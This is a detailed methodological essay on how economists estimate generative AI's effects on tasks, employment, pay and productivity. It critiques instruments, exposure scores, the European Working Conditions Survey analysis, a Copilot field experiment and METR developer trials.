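The two instruments also rank workers very differently. Cleaners and packers are among the least exposed on the generative AI index and the most exposed on the automation index. This may be why the estimates for distress differ so much. If anxiety affected everyone equally and both instruments were valid, the estimates should be similar.

The automation index is also a weak instrument. With an F-statistic of 10.3, Lee and colleagues' rule requires an estimate to be about 3.4 times its standard error to be statistically significant. The estimate for engagement passes at 3.6, but distress, at 2.9, and the other four outcomes do not. The standard errors may also be too small, because they account for similarities between workers in the same prefecture, while the index gives the same score to workers in the same industry and job type.

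Yamada and colleagues prefer a model designed for ranked answers, in which anxiety strongly increases the wish to quit. The linear estimate with the same instrument is almost exactly zero, so exposed workers are no keener to leave than similar workers in less exposed jobs. The preferred model's result depends partly on the assumption that the unmeasured causes of anxiety and of wanting to quit follow a joint normal distribution.

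The influence of that assumption is even clearer among the self-employed. In the model for work engagement, exposure has no detectable relationship with anxiety in this group (0.10, with a standard error of 0.28), yet the estimated effects of anxiety on engagement are still large and highly significant, with a precision that cannot come from the instrument.

Yamada and colleagues do not report ordinary regressions for comparison, but in their preferred model the unmeasured causes of anxiety and engagement have a correlation of 0.55, which implies that an ordinary regression would give a less negative estimate than the instrumented one. They suggest that the correlation is positive because committed workers worry more about AI. However, an instrument that makes the effect of anxiety look too negative would also produce a positive correlation, because the correlation has to offset the difference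 between that effect and the weaker relationship in the raw data.

### Does studying exposure avoid the choice to use AI?

Many researchers compare occupations by their exposure to AI instead of asking which workers use it. A programmer who avoids chatbots gets the same exposure score as one who relies on them, so no individual's choice affects the comparison. The comparison can also capture effects on non-users, such as the effect on the pay of engineers without computers in Lang's argument. Those effects would disqualify exposure as an instrument for individual use, because exposure would then affect workers other than through their own use of AI.

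Comparing occupations by exposure also dilutes any effect on users, as comparing Danish workers by their employers' encouragement did. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, an increase of 1 in an occupation group's exposure score goes with an increase of 0.55 in the share of workers using AI. A 2% pay rise for users alone would therefore create a pay gap of only about 0.55% between two groups whose scores differed by 0.5. The researchers' estimates for job postings and layoffs point towards fewer openings and more job losses in exposed occupations, but are not statistically significant. They can rule out displacement on a very large scale, but not a modest effect among users.

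A larger difficulty is that exposed occupations may already have been following different trends before ChatGPT. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used data from 2010 to August 2025 to compare American occupations with above-median and below-median exposure. A simple difference-in-differences estimate suggested that exposure had raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points. But unemployment in the two groups had not moved in parallel before ChatGPT, so the researchers concluded that the estimate was unlikely to be causal.

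The study then used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the less exposed occupations and earlier months that best match the exposed group's past, and found a negligible effect on unemployment. The pandemic may explain why the simple method failed. If less exposed occupations lost more jobs in 2020 and recovered more afterwards, unemployment in exposed occupations would have risen relative to theirs even if AI had no effect.

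The estimated effect on earnings remained, at $89 a week in 2010 prices, but it also has problems. Exposed occupations pay more, so the same percentage raise gives their workers more dollars. If one group earns $1,000 a week and another $600, a 10% raise for both widens the gap by $40. In April 2024, the official survey also replaced its fixed ceiling of $2,884 a week on recorded earnings with the average of the top 3% of earners, which would raise recorded pay most in highly paid occupations. Chen and colleagues found that earnings in exposed occupations rose especially sharply in 2024 and 2025. Matching earlier trends cannot remove the effect of a later change in how the survey measures earnings.

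The same question about earlier trends applies to a well-known finding on young workers. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose. They also compared workers within the same firm and month, which removes any shock that affects a whole firm equally, but not one that hits junior programmers in particular at many firms at once.

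Frank and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found signs of such a shock. In American unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. American interest rates also started to rise that spring, and technology firms were soon cutting back after their pandemic hiring. ChatGPT cannot have started the rise in unemployment risk, though it may have added to it. A researcher who treats November 2022 as the start would attribute both the existing rise and any later addition to AI.

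### Scores that bring selection back

An exposure score excludes individual choice only if it does not depend on who uses AI. Experts or language models can rate tasks without data on users, but some newer scores are based on records of chatbot conversations. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how unrepresentative these records are. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 52% of conversations through its business channel, but 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

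Yin and Ogut estimated the same employment equation with ten versions of an exposure score, which used the same task ratings and differed only in the source of the conversations. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign reversed when they switched from Claude's consumer channel to its business channel. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points with the latest.

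A score based on conversations is very high for programmers because so many of them use Claude. If their jobs were already declining for other reasons, as Frank and colleagues' findings suggest, the regression would attribute that decline to AI. Programmers may even have turned to Claude because their jobs were at risk, which would be the same reverse causality that affects surveys of individual workers, but at the level of occupations.

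Yin and Ogut tried to remove the imbalance by reweighting the conversations to match each occupation's share of employment. The estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft Copilot, whose users are closer to the workforce as a whole, it shrank by 42% and remained significant. Reweighting corrects only for how much each occupation is represented in the records. Within an occupation, people who use a chatbot may do different tasks from their colleagues, and the records contain nothing about people who never use one.

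Chen and colleagues also build their score from Claude conversations. It is the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in at least one prompt, which they argue avoids the bias of measuring actual adoption. Counting each task only once makes the score less sensitive to heavy users, but the score still omits a task that AI could do well if nobody in the occupation has asked Claude about it. It therefore partly reflects which occupations had started using Claude by the time Anthropic collected the data.

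## What does the 35-country European survey show once selection is addressed?

The gaps between European AI users and non-users were 13 percentage points for removed tasks and 10 for created ones. To find out whether AI caused these gaps, Henseke compared groups of workers instead of individuals, using both fixed effects and an instrument.

### The survey questions

The survey asked about AI as part of a question on the equipment people use at work. As published by Eurofound (2025), the item covered AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or recommends how to work, with ChatGPT and Midjourney among the examples. People answered yes or no, so someone who had tried a chatbot twice counted the same as someone who used one all day.

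Workers reported how far technology "has removed some of your tasks" and "has created new tasks for you", answering "to a large extent", "to some extent", "to a small extent" or "not at all". Henseke counts the first two answers as change and the other two as no change.

Neither item mentions AI or a time period. A bank clerk whose paper files went online in 2015 could truthfully say in 2024 that technology had removed tasks. If a chatbot then took over the clerk's letters, the answer would still be yes. The same problem affects the item on new tasks. If 60 of 100 professionals already report new tasks, and AI creates new tasks for 10 of the 100 regardless of their earlier answers, only four of those 10 would switch from no to yes. The survey would then record less than half of the effect, and it would record even less if AI went mainly to people whose jobs were already changing. This matters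 in practice because more than 60% of workers in the occupations with the most AI use report that technology has removed some of their tasks or created new ones.

Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, surveyed 5,342 employees in 11 EU countries and asked directly about AI's impact on their jobs and tasks, among other topics (Cedefop, 2024). Asking about AI specifically leaves out older software, but workers have to judge for themselves what caused a change. People who don't use AI will also have little to report, so their answers are not much use as a comparison. Both users and non-users can answer Henseke's broader questions.

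### From workers to cells

Henseke first excluded everyone who doesn't use a computer at work, since they would have little chance to use a chatbot there. Otherwise, part of the analysis would compare office workers with construction workers.

Henseke then divided the remaining workers into cells by country and broad occupation, such as clerical workers in Portugal. Of the 350 possible cells (35 countries times the ten broad occupations in the international classification, including the armed forces), 344 had data. For each cell, Henseke calculated the share of workers who used AI, the share who reported removed tasks, and the share who reported created tasks. The regressions relate these shares to each other and give larger cells more weight.

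Averaging within cells removes selection among workers in the same cell. If the Portuguese clerks who use AI are the ones whose jobs were already changing, this affects comparisons among those clerks but does not by itself create a link between the averages of different cells. Averaging does not remove selection between cells. Clerks in one country may use more AI than clerks in another because their work is changing faster.

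However, the cells are small. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025) set a target of 1,000 interviews in most countries. Henseke's comparison of individual computer users included 26,104 people, which would average about 76 per cell. If roughly one in six of them used AI, chance alone would typically move a cell's measured adoption rate by about 4 percentage points.

That noise reintroduces some individual selection. A cell that happens to include unusually many workers whose jobs are changing will show both more AI use and more task change. This pulls the ordinary regression estimates towards the gap between users and non-users within cells, even though the regressions use only cell averages.

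### What each control removes

The table gives Henseke's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A coefficient of 0.647 means that where AI use is 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers reporting created tasks is about 6.5 points higher.

| Equation | Tasks removed | Tasks created | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.186 (0.069) | 0.647 (0.056) | |
| Occupation fixed effects | 0.034 (0.146) | 0.401 (0.101) | |
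| Occupation and country fixed effects | 0.032 (0.089) | 0.205 (0.095) | |
| Instrumented, with both fixed effects | −0.251 (0.134) | 0.100 (0.164) | 43.2 |
| Also controlling for home working | −0.476 (0.275) | −0.006 (0.283) | 18.7 |
| Instrument built from Eurostat data | −0.238 (0.129) | 0.070 (0.225) | 32.5 |

Without controls, the regression compares very different jobs. IT professionals use more AI than machine operators and report more task change, but they probably already had more task change long before ChatGPT.

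Occupation fixed effects restrict the comparison to people in the same broad occupation, such as Danish and Romanian clerks. With them, a 10-point rise in AI use is associated with a 0.3-point increase in removed tasks, down from 1.9 points. Henseke concludes that the original association came from differences between occupations. That is the most likely explanation, but the standard error also doubled, so the new estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of 1.9 points.

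The estimate for created tasks falls less, from 6.5 points to 4.0. Adding country fixed effects halves it to about 2 points. The fixed effects remove anything that raises AI use and task change equally across a country's occupations, such as good digital infrastructure or a national tendency to answer yes to questions about technology. The remaining estimate depends on whether, for example, a larger gap in AI use between Danish professionals and other Danish workers than between the same groups elsewhere comes with a larger gap in task change too.

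The two sets of fixed effects remove about two-thirds of the original association for created tasks. The remaining third is statistically significant. It could be an effect of AI, or Danish professionals' jobs could be changing unusually fast for other reasons, leading them to use AI. The instrument is meant to distinguish these possibilities.

### Building the instrument

For each cell, Henseke multiplies the occupation's exposure to generative AI by the country's "leave-one-out" adoption rate:

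instrument = exposure of the occupation × adoption rate in the rest of the country

"Leave-one-out" here probably means that the average omits the cell's own occupation and keeps the country's others. Henseke describes exposed occupations as getting a high value where national adoption is high, which would not fit an average over the other 34 countries.

Suppose a country has three equally large groups of computer users, and AI use is 30% among professionals, 18% among clerks and 3% among machine operators. The leave-one-out rate for clerks is the average of 30% and 3%, or 16.5%. If clerks have an exposure score of 0.5, the value of their instrument is 0.5 times 16.5, or 8.25. In a country with half as much AI use in every group, the value would be about 4.1.

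Exposure alone cannot drive the estimate, because the occupation fixed effects absorb it. National adoption cannot drive it alone either, because the country fixed effects absorb most of it. The instrument works through the combination, by testing whether the difference in task change between exposed and unexposed occupations is larger in countries where AI is common. A hypothetical example with two countries shows the calculation:

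| | High-adoption country | Low-adoption country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals using AI | 32% | 10% | 22 points |
| Machine operators using AI | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| Professionals with created tasks | 56% | 48% | 8 points |
| Machine operators with created tasks | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

Being in the high-adoption country raises AI use by 20 points more for professionals than for machine operators, and created tasks by 2 points more. Dividing 2 by 20 gives 0.10, which is also Henseke's instrumented estimate for created tasks.

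The leave-one-out rate also helps with the small cells. If the sample of Portuguese clerks happens to contain many AI enthusiasts, their own answers do not enter their instrument.

### Strong evidence of selection for one outcome only

Neither instrumented estimate differs significantly from zero, and Henseke concludes that the gap between individual users and non-users largely reflects selection. The evidence for this conclusion is much stronger for removed tasks than for created ones.

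For removed tasks, the individual gap was 0.129 and the instrumented estimate is −0.251. The difference is nearly three times the instrumented estimate's standard error. If the instrument is valid and AI affects similar workers similarly, the individual gap is unlikely to be an effect of AI. The negative estimate is harder to explain. It would mean that a 10-percentage-point increase in AI use reduces the share of workers reporting removed tasks by 2.5 percentage points, and there is no obvious reason why AI would prevent tasks from being removed. The result may be due to chance, or the instrument may reflect something other than AI use.

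For created tasks, the individual gap was 0.101 and the instrumented estimate is 0.100, with a standard error of 0.164. The instrumented estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with AI causing the entire individual gap, which would mean that AI had created tasks for one user in ten. It also doesn't show that the preceding estimate of 0.205 was biased, since the drop of 0.105 is smaller than the standard error.

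The individual and cell estimates are not exactly comparable, because a cell's average includes colleagues who don't use AI but whose tasks it might also change. For example, a clerk may use a chatbot to take over a colleague's reports. The cell estimate would include the colleague's lost task, whereas the individual comparison would count it among non-users, making the gap between users and non-users smaller. The instrumented estimate also mainly describes workers whose AI use depends on national conditions, not all users.

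### Home working

Henseke's main remaining concern is that something other than AI may be changing exposed occupations most in high-adoption countries. The move to remote work is an obvious candidate. Managers and professionals are among the occupations most exposed to AI, and they are also more likely to work remotely. Eurofound finds that 60% of managers and 57% of professionals in the EU telework at least occasionally, compared with 28% of all employees.

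Henseke therefore added the share of each cell's workers who sometimes work from home. The first-stage F-statistic fell from 43.2 to 18.7, so the instrument predicted AI use much less strongly with this control. Henseke acknowledges that part of the instrument's strength comes from wider digitalisation. The estimate for created tasks dropped to almost exactly zero, but its standard error grew by about 70%. The estimate for removed tasks became more negative.

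Home working is also an imperfect measure of digital change. A hospital can replace its records system while all its nurses and clerks still work on site. The comparison of individuals controlled for online meeting tools, shared digital workspaces and collaborative robots, which measure new technology more directly. Adding these measures to the cell equations would be a useful check.

All three F-statistics are well below Lee and colleagues' threshold of 105, so the usual standard errors may understate the uncertainty, especially in the equation with home working.

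### Using companies' reports instead

The main analysis measures AI use and task change in the same interviews. If office workers in some countries are more likely to notice technology or credit it with changes, their answers could raise both measured adoption and reported task change in those countries. Country fixed effects would not remove this bias if it mainly affected exposed occupations.

Henseke's other check replaces the survey's national adoption rates with Eurostat data from companies. The instrument becomes exposure multiplied by how much the share of a country's enterprises using AI grew from 2021 to 2024. The estimates hardly change, at −0.238 for removed tasks and 0.070 for created ones, although fewer countries have the necessary data and the number of cells drops to 305.

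This is good evidence against the problem of shared survey answers, but weaker evidence against other kinds of confounding. Companies' and workers' reports of AI use were closely correlated across countries in 2024 (0.87 across 31 countries), so an instrument built from company data probably assigns high values to many of the same places as one built from workers' answers. If those places were also digitalising their offices in other ways, estimates from both instruments would be biased in the same direction.

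### Does the design address reverse causality?

Henseke says that the leave-one-out instrument addresses reverse causality, and it does when the change is confined to one cell. For example, if Portuguese clerks receive new duties and turn to AI for help, their adoption rises, but their instrument stays the same because the leave-one-out rate excludes them.

The protection is much weaker if the change affects several occupations at once. The instrument for Portuguese clerks still includes AI adoption by Portuguese managers, professionals and technicians, who also do office work. If a national programme moved public services online, all of these groups might receive new tasks and take up AI to cope with them. Each group's adoption would then raise the instrument for the others. Leaving out one occupation at a time would not help, because the remaining ones would have responded to the same programme.

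In the two-country example, suppose that AI has no effect on tasks, but that a reorganisation of office work in the high-adoption country gives new tasks to an extra 4% of professionals. Half of them start using AI as a result. This accounts for 2 of the 20 points of extra adoption, and the other 18 have unrelated causes, such as earlier access to chatbots. The instrumented estimate would be

4 points / 20 points = 0.20

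although the only link between tasks and AI runs from tasks to AI. If employers had instead handed out AI licences as part of the reorganisation, the cause would be a confounder and the estimate would be the same.

Henseke's data do not establish that any such reorganisation took place, but they suggest that one would be hard to rule out with this instrument. AI use rises more steeply with exposure in countries where AI is more common overall (correlation 0.89), which is essentially what gives the instrument its strength. But the slope is almost as closely correlated with national computer use, so the countries where exposed workers have taken up AI are mostly those with the most digital workplaces. Restricting the task analysis to computer users should weaken this overlap, but jobs within that group still differ greatly, since some people check a stock list once a day and others work on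 a screen all day.

Having 344 cells doesn't make it easier to separate the two, because the cells share 35 national environments. Henseke calculates the standard errors accordingly.

A direct test would be to multiply each occupation's exposure by the country's level of computer use and add the result as a control. The instrument would then rely on differences in AI use between equally digital countries and, judging by what happened with home working, might become too weak to be informative. Another option would be to base the instrument on national differences that have little to do with how offices are organised, such as how well the chatbots of 2024 handled each country's language. But chatbots may have worked better in the languages of richer countries, which would be a problem for this instrument too.

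### Selection, or AI fitted into existing work?

Henseke suggests that the results may arise because workers whose jobs were already changing were more likely to take up AI, or because workers were fitting AI into their existing tasks at this early stage. For example, a lawyer who drafts the same contracts with a chatbot's help may work faster without thinking that technology has removed or created a task.

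Both explanations could be true, and they account for different parts of the evidence. If AI merely fits into existing tasks, it should have little effect on the survey answers, but that doesn't explain why users report more change than non-users. Selection can explain that gap, but not why a widely used tool would leave tasks unchanged. For created tasks, it is also possible that AI had a real effect that the cells were too noisy to detect.

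To test for selection, researchers could take workers who did not use AI in 2024 and find out which of them had started by 2026. AI use that began later cannot have caused the task changes they reported in 2024. If the later adopters had already reported more change in 2024 than the workers who still didn't use AI in 2026, that would be evidence of selection.

Testing whether AI fits into existing work requires different information, ideally a list of each worker's tasks and the time spent on each, before and after adoption. If workers kept much the same tasks but spent less time on some of them, Henseke's second reading would look right. If tasks began to change only after workers adopted AI, and did not change for similar workers who hadn't adopted it, neither reading would be enough to explain the change.

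Some of the interviews needed to test for selection may already exist. Eurofound surveyed respondents in all EU countries again in November 2025 and February 2026 for its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024 follow-up surveys*. The published topics include career paths and working conditions but not AI. A single question about current AI use would be enough for the test, because respondents already answered questions about their tasks in 2024.

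The follow-ups were online and included only people who had agreed to further questions, so they may over-represent workers who are comfortable with technology. They also cannot show what the earliest adopters' jobs were like before they used AI, because those workers were already using it in 2024. The 13-point and 10-point gaps come from these workers.

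## Does randomly assigning AI tools settle the question?

In the European data, exposed workers took up AI most in countries that were already highly digital, which made AI use hard to separate from digitalization. An employer can avoid this problem by drawing names to decide who is offered an AI tool. Winners and losers will then differ only by chance in their jobs, abilities and upcoming promotions. But winners still choose whether to use the tool, so a comparison of users with non-users is still subject to selection.

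### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

Suppose an employer offers an AI tool to a random half of its staff. In each half, 40% of workers would use it regularly if they had it. These workers want the tool because they get more email than their colleagues, and it would save each of them three hours a week.

| Weekly hours on email | Would use the tool (40%) | Would not (60%) | Average |
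|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the tool | 11 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Not offered the tool | 14 | 10 | 11.6 |

Among the workers who received the offer, users spend 11 hours on email and non-users 10, so the tool seems to add an hour. But the offered half as a whole spends 1.2 hours less than the other half. This difference is the effect of the offer, or "intention-to-treat" effect, and it is free of selection bias. Using the offer as an instrument, we divide this effect by the 40-percentage-point difference in use between the halves and get the correct saving of three hours per user.

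### Copilot at 66 firms

The broadest experiment of this kind ran from September 2023 to October 2024. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds generative AI to Outlook email, Teams meetings and Word. Each firm could buy only 300 licences and agreed to assign at least 50 at random. Firms were asked to keep to the assignment for six months, while Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, but Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results.

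More than 90% of the workers assigned a licence tried Copilot, but on average they used it in only 41% of weeks. The average was 6% at one firm and 75% at another. Differences between firms explain about 26% of the variation in use, and workers' earlier habits, such as how many emails they read, explain about 12%. So even among workers who got the tool by lottery, heavy and light users had worked differently beforehand.

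The table shows weekly effects, with standard errors in brackets. Regular use means using Copilot in at least half the weeks. The documents row covers only people who already used Word regularly.

| Weekly outcome | Before | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 (0.19) | −3.56 (0.44) |
| Email conversations answered | 13.56 | −0.095 (0.12) | −0.24 (0.30) |
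| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | 0.081 (0.046) | 0.19 (0.11) |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | 0.030 (0.023) | 0.065 (0.049) |

The offer reduced email time by 1.3 hours a week, and regular use reduced it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. The ratio of these effects implies that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.

The 3.6-hour figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time. Suppose the offer also turned half the workers into occasional users who each saved half an hour. Their savings would account for 0.25 hours of the 1.29, and regular users would have saved about 2.9 hours each.

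A 2026 revision of the paper uses a broader definition of use. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the revision found that in the second half of the trial, being offered the tool saved workers 1.4 hours a week and using it saved about two. The effect of the offer is almost the same in both versions, but the effect of use depends heavily on who counts as a user.

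### Less time on the same tasks

The experiment also addresses whether AI changes what people do at work, a question the European survey left open. Dillon and colleagues found no clear shift. Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, spent about as long in meetings and completed about as many documents. The offer slightly increased the number of completed documents with several authors, from a low base of 0.14 a week, but the estimated effect of regular use was not statistically significant.

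The estimate is much more precise for email than for documents. For regular users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% fewer email conversations to 3% more. For documents, it runs from 4% fewer to 21% more, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable increase.

These results support Henseke's suggestion that workers were fitting AI into their existing tasks. The experiment assigned licences at random, so workers whose jobs were already changing were no more likely to get one, and the software's records do not depend on how much credit people give to technology. But the records contain only activity, not content. An employee who used to write replies and now checks Copilot's drafts would answer the same number of emails, although a survey might count the checking as a new task.

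Workers in both groups could use ChatGPT, and some in the control group obtained Copilot licences anyway. The experiment therefore measured what Copilot added to the AI that people already had, not the effect of having AI compared with having none.

### One licence per team

The median worker in the experiment had only one close colleague with a licence. One person with a licence can answer email faster, but a team probably can't change how it holds meetings when so few members have one. Dillon and colleagues looked for larger changes in teams with more licences and found no significant differences. But even in the half of the sample with the most licences, only 37% of close colleagues had one on average.

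A study that assigns licences to individuals can miss the effect of a reorganisation. Suppose a firm cancels a weekly meeting because Copilot can circulate a summary instead. Everyone saves that time, with or without a licence, so the cancellation creates no difference between the two groups. To detect this effect, researchers would have to assign AI to some whole teams or firms and not to others.

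An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper covering 56 firms, found that Copilot led to a statistically significant decrease in meeting time at some firms and a significant increase at an equal number. Firms may have used the tool differently, although chance alone would produce one or two significant results in each direction.

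### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Developers normally choose which of their own tasks to do with AI, and randomising tasks removes this selection, which worker fixed effects do not.

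Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tools date from early 2025 and are now far out of date, but the error of about 40 percentage points in the developers' estimates is still a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how much AI has helped them.

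### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results and called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

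Developers had come to rely on AI, and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

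Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide a benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on 80 of them and 50% on the other 20. If the developer withholds those 20, a perfectly randomised experiment will measure a saving of 5%, although the average over all 100 is 14%.

Unlike a survey of users, METR's study lacked the enthusiasts and their tasks best suited to AI, which probably made AI look worse. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias.

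The argument holds only if developers can tell where AI helps them. Those in the original trial expected AI to save them time but were slower with it, so a refusal to work without AI is weak evidence of a large gain. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked the follow-up data and found that AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. This suggests that their predictions are somewhat informative. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

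Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is more damaging than withholding tasks in advance, because it makes the two groups of tasks differ after random assignment. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the average time without AI will be too low, and the study will underestimate AI's benefit.

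The change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be attributed to progress in AI alone either, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned and they chose new tasks. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Some participants also said that they now attempted different kinds of tasks because of AI. METR's design cannot measure this change, because developers have to list each task before they learn whether they may use AI on it. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times, possibly because they had taken on extra tasks that were quick with AI but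 not very important. The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. All participants had eight hours to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

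Everyone had the same task, so nobody could withhold the tasks best suited to AI. People who dislike working without AI also had less reason to refuse to take part. But the experiment compares two AI models on one task, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

### Pay, hiring and colleagues

None of these experiments measured wages. Six months is often too short for a pay review, and an employee who saves an hour on email may just have an easier week. Dillon and colleagues suggest that such savings could explain why workers like AI tools even though Danish users' earnings did not change. A lottery within a firm would also miss any pay rise that went to everyone in an occupation, as in Lang's argument about engineers and computers.

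For a similar reason, the Copilot experiment could not show whether firms would recruit fewer graduates once AI was widespread, because it compared people who already had jobs. It may also have missed effects on colleagues. If licence holders wrote clearer emails that saved everyone else 15 minutes a week, the difference between the groups would understate the total benefit. If they passed extra work to colleagues, the difference would overstate the benefit.

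METR has had to estimate AI's effects on a whole organisation without random assignment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, staff surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company without AI, so the 80% figure depends on how well METR could rule out other causes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the reasoning hard for outsiders to check.

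Longer experiments would help measure effects on pay and hiring, but they are hard to maintain because the control group eventually gets AI too, just as the control group in the computer giveaway got computers. Suppose the Copilot experiment had continued until the difference in regular use between the two groups fell from 36 percentage points to 10. If the estimated effect of the offer still had a standard error of 0.19 hours, the estimated effect of regular use would have a standard error of about 1.9 hours. Even a true saving of 3.6 hours a week would then often be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

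## What does an estimate near zero mean when the likely direction of bias is known?

Neither the European survey nor the Danish payroll study assigned AI at random, so their estimates may still be biased. The most likely remaining confounder in the European data is wider digitalisation that changes exposed jobs most where AI use is highest. This would push the estimates up, which Henseke argues makes the null result "more rather than less informative".

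The argument runs as follows:

1. The estimated effect of AI use is near zero.
2. Any remaining bias is upward, so the true effect is no larger than the estimate.
3. Therefore, sampling error aside, the true effect is either near zero or negative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it limits only positive effects.

### A ceiling without a floor

In a large sample, the estimate equals the true effect plus the bias. If the estimate is zero and the bias is 3 points upward, the true effect is −3 points. A larger upward bias would mean a more harmful effect.

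Upward bias in a near-zero estimate matters little if only a positive effect is plausible, but many people worry that AI reduces jobs and pay. Suppose AI lets firms do the same work with 3% fewer staff, and the firms that adopt it would otherwise have increased employment by 3 percentage points more than other firms. Employment would then grow at about the same rate in both groups, and the estimate would be close to zero even though AI had reduced employment at the adopting firms by 3%.

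The same applies to the Danish earnings estimates, which rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. If users' pay would have risen by an extra 1% without chatbots, and the study's correction for earlier trends missed this, the range of −2 to 2% becomes −3 to 1%. The largest possible gain is then smaller, but a 3% reduction in pay is also possible.

When the bias is downward, as METR believes it was in its follow-up trial, an estimate near zero is a lower bound on the true effect, which could be large and positive.

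### The same zero with and without an effect

The model of two-way influence shows how much depends on the second premise. In that model, β is the effect of AI use on job change, γ is the effect of job change on AI use, and u and v are the other causes of each. The ordinary regression estimate is zero in all three of these cases:

| β | γ | Variance of u and of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
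| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first case, AI changes jobs substantially, but people whose jobs are changing use it less, perhaps because they are too busy with new duties to try it. The estimate is then (0.5 − 0.5) / 1.25 = 0. In the second case, job change leads people to use AI, and AI makes their jobs more stable. In the third case, AI use and job change don't affect each other.

All three cases produce a variance of 0.8 for job change, the same variance for AI use, and no correlation between the two. A researcher who knows that γ is positive can rule out the first and third cases, but that knowledge has to come from outside these data.

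Henseke has some evidence about the direction of the bias. Controlling for home working, a sign of digital change, lowered both instrumented estimates, as we would expect if digitalisation had inflated them. But each drop was smaller than the standard error of the new estimate. The remaining bias also need not have the same direction as the bias that the control removed.

### What the European intervals exclude

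Henseke's main instrumented estimates have wide 95% confidence intervals:

| | Tasks removed | Tasks created |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented estimate (standard error) | −0.251 (0.134) | 0.100 (0.164) |
| 95% interval | −0.51 to 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.42 |
| Gap between individual users and non-users | 0.129 | 0.101 |

Henseke's argument works best for removed tasks, because the interval there excludes the individual gap and upward bias would put the true effect even further below that gap.

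The estimate for created tasks does not separate selection from a real effect. Knowing that the bias is upward does not help, because it only makes an effect above 0.42 less likely, and hardly anyone would have expected one that large.

Danish workers' reports help show how wide a range of effects this interval allows. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8% of chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative said chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% where employers had taken some initiative. These workers may have misjudged the cause of their new tasks, and they all worked in highly exposed occupations. But Henseke's estimate for created tasks is consistent with AI having created tasks for 8% or even 17% of European users.

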